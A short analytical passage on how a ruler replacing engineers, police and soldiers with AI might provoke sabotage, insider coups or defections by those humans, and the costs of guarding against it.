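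Most engineers would probably try something safer than a coup first. They could leave parts of the system undocumented, find faults in every test of the new AI, or warn that the machines will fail without them. The ruler could not easily tell such delays from honest caution. Engineers could also emigrate, but AI good enough to replace them at home might leave them fewer jobs abroad.

Generals and police officers, like the engineers, have a reason to act early. If they expect AI to replace even a ruler's loyal supporters, they may decide to oppose the ruler while they still have weapons and people who follow their orders. Officers who expect to lose their jobs also have less reason to obey an order to attack a crowd, so the risk of mass defection could rise at the same time as the risk of an insider coup.

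A ruler could reduce the danger from engineers by keeping enough loyal police and soldiers until the new AI has proved reliable. However, the ruler would have to pay for both forces at once and persuade the police and soldiers that they will not be replaced next.
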